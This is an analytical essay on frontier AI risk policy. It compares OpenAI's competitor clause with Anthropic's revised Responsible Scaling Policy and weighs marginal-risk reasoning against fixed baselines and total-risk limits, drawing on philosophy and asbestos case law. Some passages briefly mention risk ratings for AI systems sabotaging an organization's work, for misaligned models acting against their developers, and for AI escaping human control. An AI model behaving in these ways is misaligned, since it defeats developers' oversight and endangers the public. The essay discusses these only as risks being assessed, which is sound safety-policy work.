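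The last condition limits a race between companies, but it allows a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 45% and still be more protective. The harm this would do depends on how many people would otherwise have gone to the rival. If 250 people would try to misuse OpenAI's model but never look for another, about 13 of them get help under the old safeguards and about 138 under the new ones. The main limit on such a drop is therefore the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. To apply it, OpenAI would have to estimate how malicious people choose between models, which nobody can observe directly.

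If the rival later strengthened its safeguards to 60%, OpenAI would have to raise its own again to stay ahead. The clause thus allows for the possibility that a baseline of hosted models becomes safer. But OpenAI would need to notice the improvement, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defenses.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause does cover Critical systems, but it applies only if the rival released its model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI would still have to meet the three conditions.

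Rivals' models also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which means reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence about how those companies protect them. The duty to announce a change applies only when OpenAI adjusts its requirements under the competitor clause. If the group instead found ordinary safeguards sufficient partly because similar models were already available, OpenAI would have no specific duty to disclose that reason.

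The framework was still in use in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI applied it to Astra, a model still in development, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The company paused whatever internal work on the model did not yet meet stricter security requirements, isolated Astra's test environments, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent for risky actions.

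OpenAI was not the only company with such a model. Anthropic had reported in April that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. OpenAI nevertheless did not mention rivals' models in its announcement, and every measure it announced tightened its controls. This shows that OpenAI does not automatically relax its controls when a rival has a capable model, though it is only one case, and OpenAI could invoke the clause only if a rival's safeguards were weaker than its own.

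### Comparisons inside the thresholds

A company can also take existing technology into account when it defines what counts as dangerous, without a separate clause. OpenAI tracks a danger under its framework only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm at the same scale and cost with existing tools. The criteria that include this test draw partly on Meta's safety framework. Under its 2025 framework, Amazon looks for help beyond what existing research and tools provide.

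When a company defines a dangerous model by comparison with existing tools, the baseline date determines whether rivals' models can affect the definition. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as its example of a baseline, so a rival's latest release should not raise its threshold. Amazon sets no date. If its "existing tools" include other AI models, the threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger one, and a model that would have counted as dangerous last year may not count this year.

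Outsiders may not notice that a company's threshold has risen with its rivals' abilities, because the company can still report that its model did not cross the threshold. A company that invokes OpenAI's competitor clause, by contrast, has to acknowledge that it is making an exception. Williams and colleagues point out that some companies that compare themselves with competitors offer no detailed justification for doing so.

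### Legal requirements in California and Europe

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The document is the company's safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act.

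The legal framework covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*. The severe harms it addresses include a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in damage. If the risk remaining after all safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail.

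This deployment rule has no exception for cases where rivals are less careful. To relax its safeguards under the competitor clause, OpenAI would therefore still have to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable under its legal framework. This constrains OpenAI, but the company sets the acceptable level itself, using capability tiers and its own safety margins. It may also draw on market analyses and experience with other deployed models when it assesses the risk, so a rival's model could influence the outcome.

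### How Anthropic changed its commitments

Anthropic began with a stricter promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the original policy of September 2023 matched levels of capability with the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time, with an exception for emergencies. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels.

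Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. By its own account, it had previously promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It aims to meet the industry-wide recommendations but does not promise to do so if other companies don't.

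The difference between what Anthropic promises and the recommended standard is small for some dangers and large for others. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to meet the standard continuously. These include filters that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model weights.

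The gap is wider for models that could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer protect such models against even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about the fourth level of a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. Anthropic itself promises to apply at least its existing protections to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to the threat.

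Some further commitments depend on what rivals do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that can fully automate its research staff's work at competitive cost, or that have probably brought about a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic sets out three situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
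- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay its own models if necessary.
- A competitor has adopted a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

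The list contains no firm commitment for the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which a competitor is about as advanced as Anthropic and poorly protected. In that case, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing but is not required to. Its promise to match careful competitors requires evidence about all of them, so a single careless company releases Anthropic from it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also handle uncertainty differently. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak before it can relax its own, so if it can't tell, it must maintain its usual standard. Anthropic takes on a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so the duty may not apply when that evidence is missing. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the necessary information and will have to use its judgment. But it promises to maintain certain protections whatever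 its rivals do, while OpenAI's clause could in principle apply to any of the dangers its framework tracks.

### Anthropic's rules for arguing from marginal risk

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, also regulates how Anthropic may use such comparisons to justify its decisions. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems look less risky given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

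The word "unavoidably" limits how much of the risk from competitors' systems Anthropic should subtract from its own. If competitors speed up their work because Anthropic has released a stronger model, part of that risk was avoidable, and Anthropic should not subtract that part. The policy gives no method for separating avoidable risk from unavoidable risk.

The rules apply to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Even when it believes that it adds little to the danger from other companies' models, it promises to acknowledge any of its own models that pose significant absolute risks. If it decides that the risk from systems like its own across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must also explain four things:

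1. How its models and protections, present and planned, compare with those of its competitors.
2. How that comparison affected its assessment of the risk.
3. What benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or developing stronger ones.
4. What it has done to warn the public and encourage suitable regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both give explicit approval.

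| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the provision applies | OpenAI confirms that another developer has a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards | Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead |
| What the company may then do | Reduce the safeguards it requires in that field | Continue developing and deploying its models |
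| What it must disclose | The change, and information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's | The four explanations listed above |
| Who decides | Top leadership, with oversight from a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and also the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Minimum protection | More than the other developer provides | For known chemical and biological weapons, at least the existing level |

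Anthropic's rules require a fuller public explanation than OpenAI's and can give people outside management a veto. But the company itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so the full explanation might appear months after a release, although it does publish a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already examined. Relying on marginal risk does not oblige Anthropic to arrange a review by outside experts unless a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version, or the trust asks for a review.

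### What the 2026 Risk Reports relied on

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, in February. It committed to assessing each danger in two ways. The marginal assessment covers the risk that Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems, and the "absolute" assessment covers the risk that the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

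This is an unusual meaning of absolute risk. It resembles asking what would happen if everyone behaved as you do, and it can differ greatly from the total risk the industry poses. A company with strong protections could correctly report a low absolute risk in this sense while careless competitors kept the total high. The measure is still useful because it leaves out competitors' protections, so a company can't excuse its own weak protections by pointing to theirs.

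Anthropic rated the danger from AI systems that sabotage an organization's work, and from known chemical and biological weapons, as very low but not negligible. It rated the danger from automated research as very low, and from new chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. The report's summary gives these low ratings and the benefits of Anthropic's work as the case for continuing. It does not argue that competitors would have caused the same harm anyway.

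Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that might act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents but still considered the risk of the most serious harms to be low. By its own ratings, industry-wide risk had probably not reached the high level that would trigger the four explanations.

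In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) confirms that the August report covered both absolute and marginal risk, and approves of this. thezvi also notes that the trust could have asked for an outside review but had not. The ratings are therefore largely Anthropic's own judgment, and they determine whether the stricter rules apply.

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of its strongest models at the time. Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only inside the company. The commentary suggests several possible reasons, including that the model might be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors advance faster. If concern about competitors played a part, Anthropic was considering how the model's release would change what other developers did next. A comparison with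 the models already available leaves out that effect.

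## The case for a baseline fixed at an earlier date

When a company releases a model after comparing it with the models already available, the new model can raise the baseline for the next decision. A company can avoid this by comparing every model with the world as it was in a fixed earlier year, such as 2023.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) call the fixed kind a pre-AI baseline and the moving kind a post-AI baseline. They worry that if developers shift toward post-AI baselines, the total risk could become unacceptable through steps that each look safe. A fixed baseline keeps that increase visible, though it does not prevent it. The marginal risk figure for a new model includes every dangerous ability that people lacked at the baseline date, even if other models already offer it.

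Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer could follow all three and still use a post-AI baseline, as long as it said so. The third recommendation is the most demanding because no company controls the risk from its rivals' models and nobody can recall weights that are already public. Preparation therefore has to begin while the risk still looks tolerable.

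### What companies compare their models with

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they specify a baseline inconsistently. The details are in two other surveys from 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* and the brief by Williams and colleagues. The table shows the policies as of 2025.

| Company | What it compared a model with | Type of baseline |
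|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Tools and information currently available, including open-weight models | Moving |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other advanced models | Moving |
| Amazon | Other public research or existing tools | Unclear |
| Google | For security levels, publicly available models with weaker security | Moving |
| OpenAI | For some thresholds, the tools or the pace of work in a stated year; for safeguards, rivals' models | Both |
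| Anthropic | For its first assessment of a model, the world of 2023; for safeguards, rivals' models | Both |

Meta's policy shows how a moving baseline can keep dangerous models from being classed as critical. According to Williams and colleagues, a model reached Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, either model would be enough to cause the catastrophe, so neither would be necessary for it. Read literally, the rule would class neither as critical. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the rule in practice.

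The Frontier Model Forum warned of the same gradual increase, which it called "risk creep", but it called the choice between fixed and moving baselines an open question. Its members are the companies in the table, and several of them use the method it warned about. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is blunter and calls it bad policy for a developer to justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's own previous release.

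*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most mature safety-critical industries judge whether a risk is acceptable against a stable baseline. Williams and colleagues describe an exception in European transport regulation, where one principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but if regulators apply the principle strictly, the risk can only stay level or fall. The danger with AI models comes from using a moving baseline and also accepting small increases over it.

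### Fixed dates in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a fixed baseline at two points. One is the test for whether a harm is "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it without frontier AI, using only older tools such as those of 2021. Suppose a rival's model already lets novices make a biological weapon. OpenAI would still count the danger as net new, because novices could not make one without frontier AI. Meta used the same phrase but counted other companies' advanced models among the existing tools, so the danger would no longer be new by its test.

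The other is the capability thresholds. For the High threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. For AI systems that speed up AI research, OpenAI uses 2024. A model reaches High if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would, relative to how they worked in 2024. One sign of Critical is that OpenAI can, for several months, develop new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives no year for cybersecurity.

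Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses 2023 as a baseline in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team that includes recent PhDs from leading programs could use it to design and deploy such a weapon, when the team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

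Without that footnote, the threshold could become impossible to cross. Once any available model could replace the specialists, no team would need to recruit one even without a newer model, so every later model would stay below the threshold. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so even with the footnote, Anthropic's baseline includes whatever help GPT-4 could give.

### A fixed threshold with moving safeguards

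OpenAI and Anthropic can both use a fixed baseline to classify a model and a moving one to decide how strongly to protect it. The two uses can be consistent. Rivals' releases don't change whether a model has an ability that would have been a serious new danger in 2021, but they do affect how much harm a particular filter prevents, because the people it blocks may use a rival's model instead.

In the invented example from the first section, a novice's chance of success is 2% with a search engine, 6% with the best existing open-weight model and 7% with a new one. Suppose a company calls a model dangerous if it raises that chance by at least 4 percentage points. The new model adds 5 points over the search engine, so with that baseline the company must treat it as dangerous. If the company wants to weaken the safeguards because a substitute exists, it has to argue for that explicitly. If the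 baseline is the open-weight model instead, the new one adds only 1 point, which is below the threshold, and the company doesn't have to justify weaker safeguards.

A fixed threshold does not protect anyone by itself, because a company could correctly classify all its models as dangerous and still lower its safeguards each time a rival did. The threshold does add a record that the danger exists and a decision that outsiders can question. Their value depends on whether the company must disclose the decision, as OpenAI must under its competitor clause.

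### Estimating the harm without language models first

A baseline can also be an amount of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate the damage that criminals would do with little or no use of AI, and then how much language models add. Their method, developed at the research organization SaferAI, breaks the expected harm from one kind of attack into four factors:

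expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year without AI, succeed 10% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success. The baseline is 20 successes and $20 million of damage a year. If a model raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to 6, the success rate to 15% and the damage per success to $1.2 million, there are 54 successes and $64.8 million of damage a year. The added harm is $44.8 million a year, and total damage more than triples even though no single factor grows by more than half.

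The researchers estimate the baseline from past attack rates, case studies and incident reports, and have an expert review each scenario. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and an expert who spots a falsified number may still accept an honest mistake.

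Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine human experts did this for one scenario. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts, but the simulated estimates of total risk were lower than the human ones. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected harm above the baseline. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

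The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. The method's structure is more useful at this stage than its results. Once they have a baseline for a scenario, they can estimate the effect of a stronger model from its benchmark scores without running a new trial, and compare models released years apart. They can also check the estimates against recorded events. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage over the baseline and recorded damage barely changes, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

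Subtracting a baseline makes less sense for AI systems that escape human control, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Criminals attacked hospitals before language models existed, but no AI system could escape human control in a world without capable AI. The baseline risk of escape is therefore zero, and marginal risk measured from a fixed baseline equals total risk.

### Which year, and how much of the old world to keep

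The choice of baseline year is partly arbitrary, as OpenAI's use of both 2021 and 2024 suggests. If a novice's chance of success was 2% in 2021 and 3% in 2023, a model that raises it to 7% adds 5 percentage points to the 2021 baseline but 4 to the 2023 baseline. A company with a 5-point threshold could keep its model below the threshold by choosing 2023.

The usual reply is that a baseline can be useful without being uniquely correct. Climate scientists measure global warming from the average temperature of 1850 to 1900, and a different reference period would change the headline figure without changing the trend. The same is true for model releases if a company sets the date and the threshold together and then changes neither. The greater danger is that the company later moves the date forward, which would make the risk added in the meantime part of the baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI both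 leave themselves some room to do this. Anthropic gives 2023 as an example, with "e.g.", and OpenAI does the same with 2021 in its net-new test, though it uses 2021 without qualification in its High threshold for biology.

An assessor who chooses a baseline year must also decide what to freeze. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a historical standard ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment raises a novice's chance of success from 2% in 2021 to 4% today, and a new model raises it to 7%. The increase since 2021 is 5 points, but the new model accounts for only 3 of them. An assessor can correct for this by freezing only the AI systems and letting everything else change. Anthropic's footnote fits this approach, since it limits the AI models to those of 2023 and doesn't mention other technology. OpenAI's reference to the "tools available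 in 2021" could mean freezing laboratory equipment as well.

Freezing only AI creates a different difficulty, because nobody can observe the present without it. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, many scientists and programmers have changed how they work, and recent crime figures include AI-assisted crimes. Experimenters can bar a control group from using language models, but they can't restore the habits and websites of 2021. The best remedy is to record the baseline early and preserve the data. This works better for a novice's score on a fixed set of tasks than for the number of attacks that would have happened this year.

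Anthropic encountered the problem in its threshold for automated research, which depends partly on AI progress doubling because of AI's contribution. It defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would produce in two. Suppose AI developers' effective computing power, which reflects both added hardware and better algorithms, once grew ninefold a year without significant help from AI. Today it still grows ninefold a year, but would grow only threefold if researchers had no AI tools. Two years of threefold growth equal one year of ninefold growth, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than it used to be. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that such a case would not cross the threshold, because progress as a whole had not accelerated. It added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

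### What a fixed baseline cannot tell a single developer

A developer deciding whether to withhold a model wants to know what withholding it would achieve. In the example with the 6% open-weight model, withholding the new model would keep a novice's chance of success at 6% instead of 7%. Measured against the fixed baseline, the increase is 5 percentage points, of which the developer can prevent only 1. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company held to a historical standard could fall behind less careful rivals, and that companies may be unable to sustain such a standard unless the whole industry or several governments adopt it.

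Supporters can accept this and still want the fixed-baseline figure, because it is more useful to people who can influence more than one developer. A government that sets rules for the whole industry needs to know how much risk language models have added in total, and it could not work that out from a series of 1-point increases reported by separate companies. The forum's point about rivals is an objection to requiring strict safeguards whatever others do, not to measuring from a fixed date. A company could publish both the 5-point and the 1-point figures and explain which one it acted on.

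The forum suggests a compromise in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as those prevailing in the industry and share enough information for others to do the same. But prevailing standards are a moving baseline. If most developers weakened their safeguards, another developer could weaken its own and still keep this commitment.

A fixed threshold also becomes less informative with time. Once every leading model far exceeds what people could do in 2021, the threshold no longer separates a routine release from an unusually dangerous one. A company would then need further thresholds at higher levels of ability, still measured from the same date, and would have to decide how much added risk is too much.

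## The case for judging total risk instead

A company that measures added risk from a fixed date still has to set a limit. Critics of marginal risk think the limit should apply to the total risk a model poses, with nothing subtracted for what rivals do. If a model has an unacceptable chance of killing a great many people, its developer should not release it, even if several other companies already offer something equally dangerous.

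David Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued from ordinary norms in April 2026 for judging total risk. Suppose a laboratory makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and its security is so poor that each month it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic. Its director learns that a second laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously does not make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that many people would accept it from someone putting everyone's lives at risk.

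The example supports the norm, but the laboratory would also fail a marginal assessment. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them if their accidents are independent, so closing either would remove about 10 percentage points of risk. The two approaches disagree only when the harm would happen anyway. Suppose instead that both laboratories mailed samples of the same virus to anyone who asked, so that a terrorist refused by one could get it from the other. Many people would still think each laboratory was acting wrongly, and the total-risk view depends on that judgment.

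Practice in other industries partly supports Krueger. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. But they note that people in biosecurity sometimes reason from marginal risk. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add fairly little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen is harder to justify. Unlike AI developers, those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight.

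Krueger also objects that marginal reasoning discourages cooperation. He thinks companies should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks. When they calculate marginal risk instead, each company treats its rivals' behavior as fixed. He adds that a developer could stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. One reader replied that people who defend Anthropic's existence don't rely on marginal risk, because they believe the company improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the acceptance of marginal risk as a policy concept, whatever reasons particular people have for their work.

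### The Berkeley recommendations

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2025, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend trials that compare what people can do with a model and without AI. They also see some value in comparing a new model with those already available. But they reject using earlier open-weight releases as the baseline for judging the next one. They warn that, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, the total risk could grow exponentially if each release justified another.

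They are less strict than Krueger, since they still look for "substantial" increases over standard tools such as internet searches. They define substantial as anything more than detectable, and would generally set the limit for intolerable risk at about that level, before the danger becomes severe. For open-weight models, they suggest staying well below a human expert's ability, perhaps at half that level. Some of their limits would apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can get around those safeguards or train them away.

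The same researchers argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) that companies should not set these limits alone, just as food and drug manufacturers do not have the final word on whether their own products are safe. Independent bodies could set thresholds for the whole AI industry, and a company whose model approached one would need a response plan that included refusing to release it.

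### Whether an act can be wrong if it makes no difference

If a criminal could have gotten the same help from another model, withholding one model would not have saved the victim. The total-risk view therefore has to explain why releasing that model was wrong. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes the general problem. If enough people chose differently, they could prevent or reduce a serious harm, such as climate change, but no single person's choice seems to matter.

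In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considered a simpler case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully claim that the man would have died anyway. If an act could be wrong only because of its own effects, neither would have done anything wrong, which Parfit considered absurd. He concluded that an act that does no harm by itself may still be wrong if it causes harm together with other people's acts.

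By this principle, two companies that release equally dangerous models can both act wrongly, even if a criminal needed only one of the models. But Parfit did not want to condemn everyone with some connection to a harm. He counted only the smallest group of people who could have prevented it by all acting differently. Two of his examples show how this works:

- One person tricks a victim into drinking a poison that causes a painful death within minutes. A second person, for reasons of his own, kills the victim painlessly before the poison takes effect. Both belong to the group, because the victim would have lived only if both had acted differently.
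- The poisoner acts as before. The second person can save someone else's life, but only in a way that also kills the dying victim at once and without pain. He does so because the victim is about to die anyway. Only the poisoner belongs to the group, because without the poison the second person would not have killed anyone.

A developer might compare itself to the second person in the second example, arguing that a rival has already made the harm unavoidable and that another release at least brings some benefits. The comparison works only for a developer that would have withheld its model if its rivals had withheld theirs. One that would have released its model anyway is more like the second person in the first example.

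Parfit later rejected his own argument. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his and that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what people do together. He now held that the two shooters together act wrongly, but that neither does if each act is judged by its actual results. Each still deserves blame if he believed he was ending a life that would otherwise have continued. If they agreed on the plan beforehand, each also did wrong by making the other more likely to shoot. If they had no shared plan and each was certain that the other would shoot, their blame depends on their motives. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a chapter that also argues against Parfit's earlier view, likewise ties wrongness in such cases to people's intentions.

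The later view is more favorable to a developer who can point to a substitute, but only if the developer can be certain that holding back would achieve nothing. Parfit argued that each person should try to make the better choice if trying can do no harm and there is even the slightest chance that enough others will make it too. He saw a different problem when acting alone has a drawback, because each person then needs to predict what the others will do.

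### What courts do when nobody can prove the cause

English courts normally require someone who sues for negligence to show that, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This "but for" test fails workers who breathed asbestos dust at several jobs and later developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. If six employers exposed a worker equally, each could argue that the fatal dust probably came from one of the other five, and all six would escape liability.

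In 2002 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed such workers to sue any of the employers without proving which exposure had caused the disease. Lord Hoffmann restated the rule in the same court's *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006) and recalled that all the judges in the 2002 case had emphasized how exceptional it was.

*Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016) concerned lung cancer rather than mesothelioma. James Heneghan died of the disease after six successive employers had exposed him to asbestos. Biological evidence could not establish which exposure caused the cancer, but statistics could show how much each employer had raised his risk. The trial judge applied the exception from the mesothelioma cases.

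These cases support the total-risk view less than they may seem to. The courts stopped requiring proof that a particular employer caused the disease, but they still asked whether each employer had added to the risk. In a 2011 case, the UK Supreme Court found a company liable after its asbestos had raised a worker's risk only 18% above the risk from the surrounding environment. That 18% is itself a marginal risk. A developer could not use these rulings to excuse a small contribution merely because nobody could prove it was decisive. But the rulings would not obviously make a developer liable if its release had added no risk.

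### Anthropic's collective action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) came close to a total-risk rule, but in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would do better by cooperating but no one gains by acting alone. The company argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that one developer's pause could increase it.

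A table with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Each figure is the total expected harm from two equally advanced companies.

| | Company B continues | Company B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company A continues | 100 | 105 |
| Company A pauses | 105 | 10 |

If Company B will continue regardless, a pause by Company A raises the total risk from 100 to 105, because a careful company loses its influence. A rule that made only Company A pause would therefore increase the risk. Company B can reason the same way, so both continue, even though the total would be 10 if both paused.

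But by pausing, Company A might persuade Company B to pause too. If the chance of that were 10%, the expected harm would be 95.5, slightly less than if both continued. With these numbers, pausing reduces the expected harm whenever the chance is above about 5%. The collective action argument therefore depends on how others would respond, and on whether a pause that nobody copied would make things worse.

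Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy according to GovAI, thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would probably backfire now. He expects it would make the company look alarmist and help other developers raise money and recruit staff, and that some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. He also argues that a company is more persuasive when it proposes a truce while it is winning. He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, and he thinks pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances. But he doubts that anyone can define those circumstances well enough now to make a binding promise.

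His other arguments concern what the old promise did inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would become capable enough to need protection against government-backed attacks. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. The prospect of such a pause or slowdown also distorted the company's assessment of risk, since it gave staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and he credits the old policy with achieving one, which was to make Anthropic's models harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

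Karnofsky has a personal stake in the question, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Critics mentioned the financial interests of the company's leaders, but most of their objections were to the policy itself.

Some people said Anthropic had broken a promise. They recalled employees describing the policy as binding and believed that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples and had always expected the policy to change fundamentally. GovAI pointed out that the commitment had always been conditional. The policy's second version broadened the original exception for emergencies to cover any competitor that was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. But GovAI also faulted Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

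Another criticism was that a careful developer behaves less cautiously when it speeds up to keep pace with a reckless one, which makes it harder to explain why the world is safer with the careful developer in the lead. Anthropic can answer that it still protects its models better than a reckless rival would, but it has to keep showing that the difference is large enough to matter.

Critics also objected that Karnofsky treated political will as beyond Anthropic's control. They argued that its leaders might make a pause more likely by telling the public that one was possible and desirable. GovAI accept that the collective action problem is real, but say that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it has so far. They still prefer the new policy to a promise that the company would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied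 on the exception, they argue, it would have had a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

### A rule for one developer and a rule for all

Krueger and Karnofsky are partly answering different questions. Krueger's norm limits what a company may do to other people, and it applies even if someone else will do the same. Karnofsky mainly asks which policy would reduce the danger most. Someone who accepts the norm cannot settle the matter from the table, but even they might hesitate to hold back if doing so made a catastrophe much more likely.

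Supporters of judging marginal risk and supporters of judging total risk have less to disagree about if a limit applies to every developer. A company could no longer point to a reckless rival if the same law stopped the rival too. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide whether developers' arguments for safety are good enough, and that countries harmonize their standards. A common rule could also make security cheaper. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer needs to protect its model weights against the strongest attackers that are outside a credible safety regime, so companies inside the regime would not have to guard against one another.

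Critics of the new policy pointed out that the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that follow it to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. This weakens the claim that a common rule is unachievable, though the companies make the judgment themselves. Williams and colleagues add that the code leaves some room for comparisons. It appears to let a company consider available open-weight models when deciding how securely to protect its own, but it is less clear whether the company may do the same for other safeguards.

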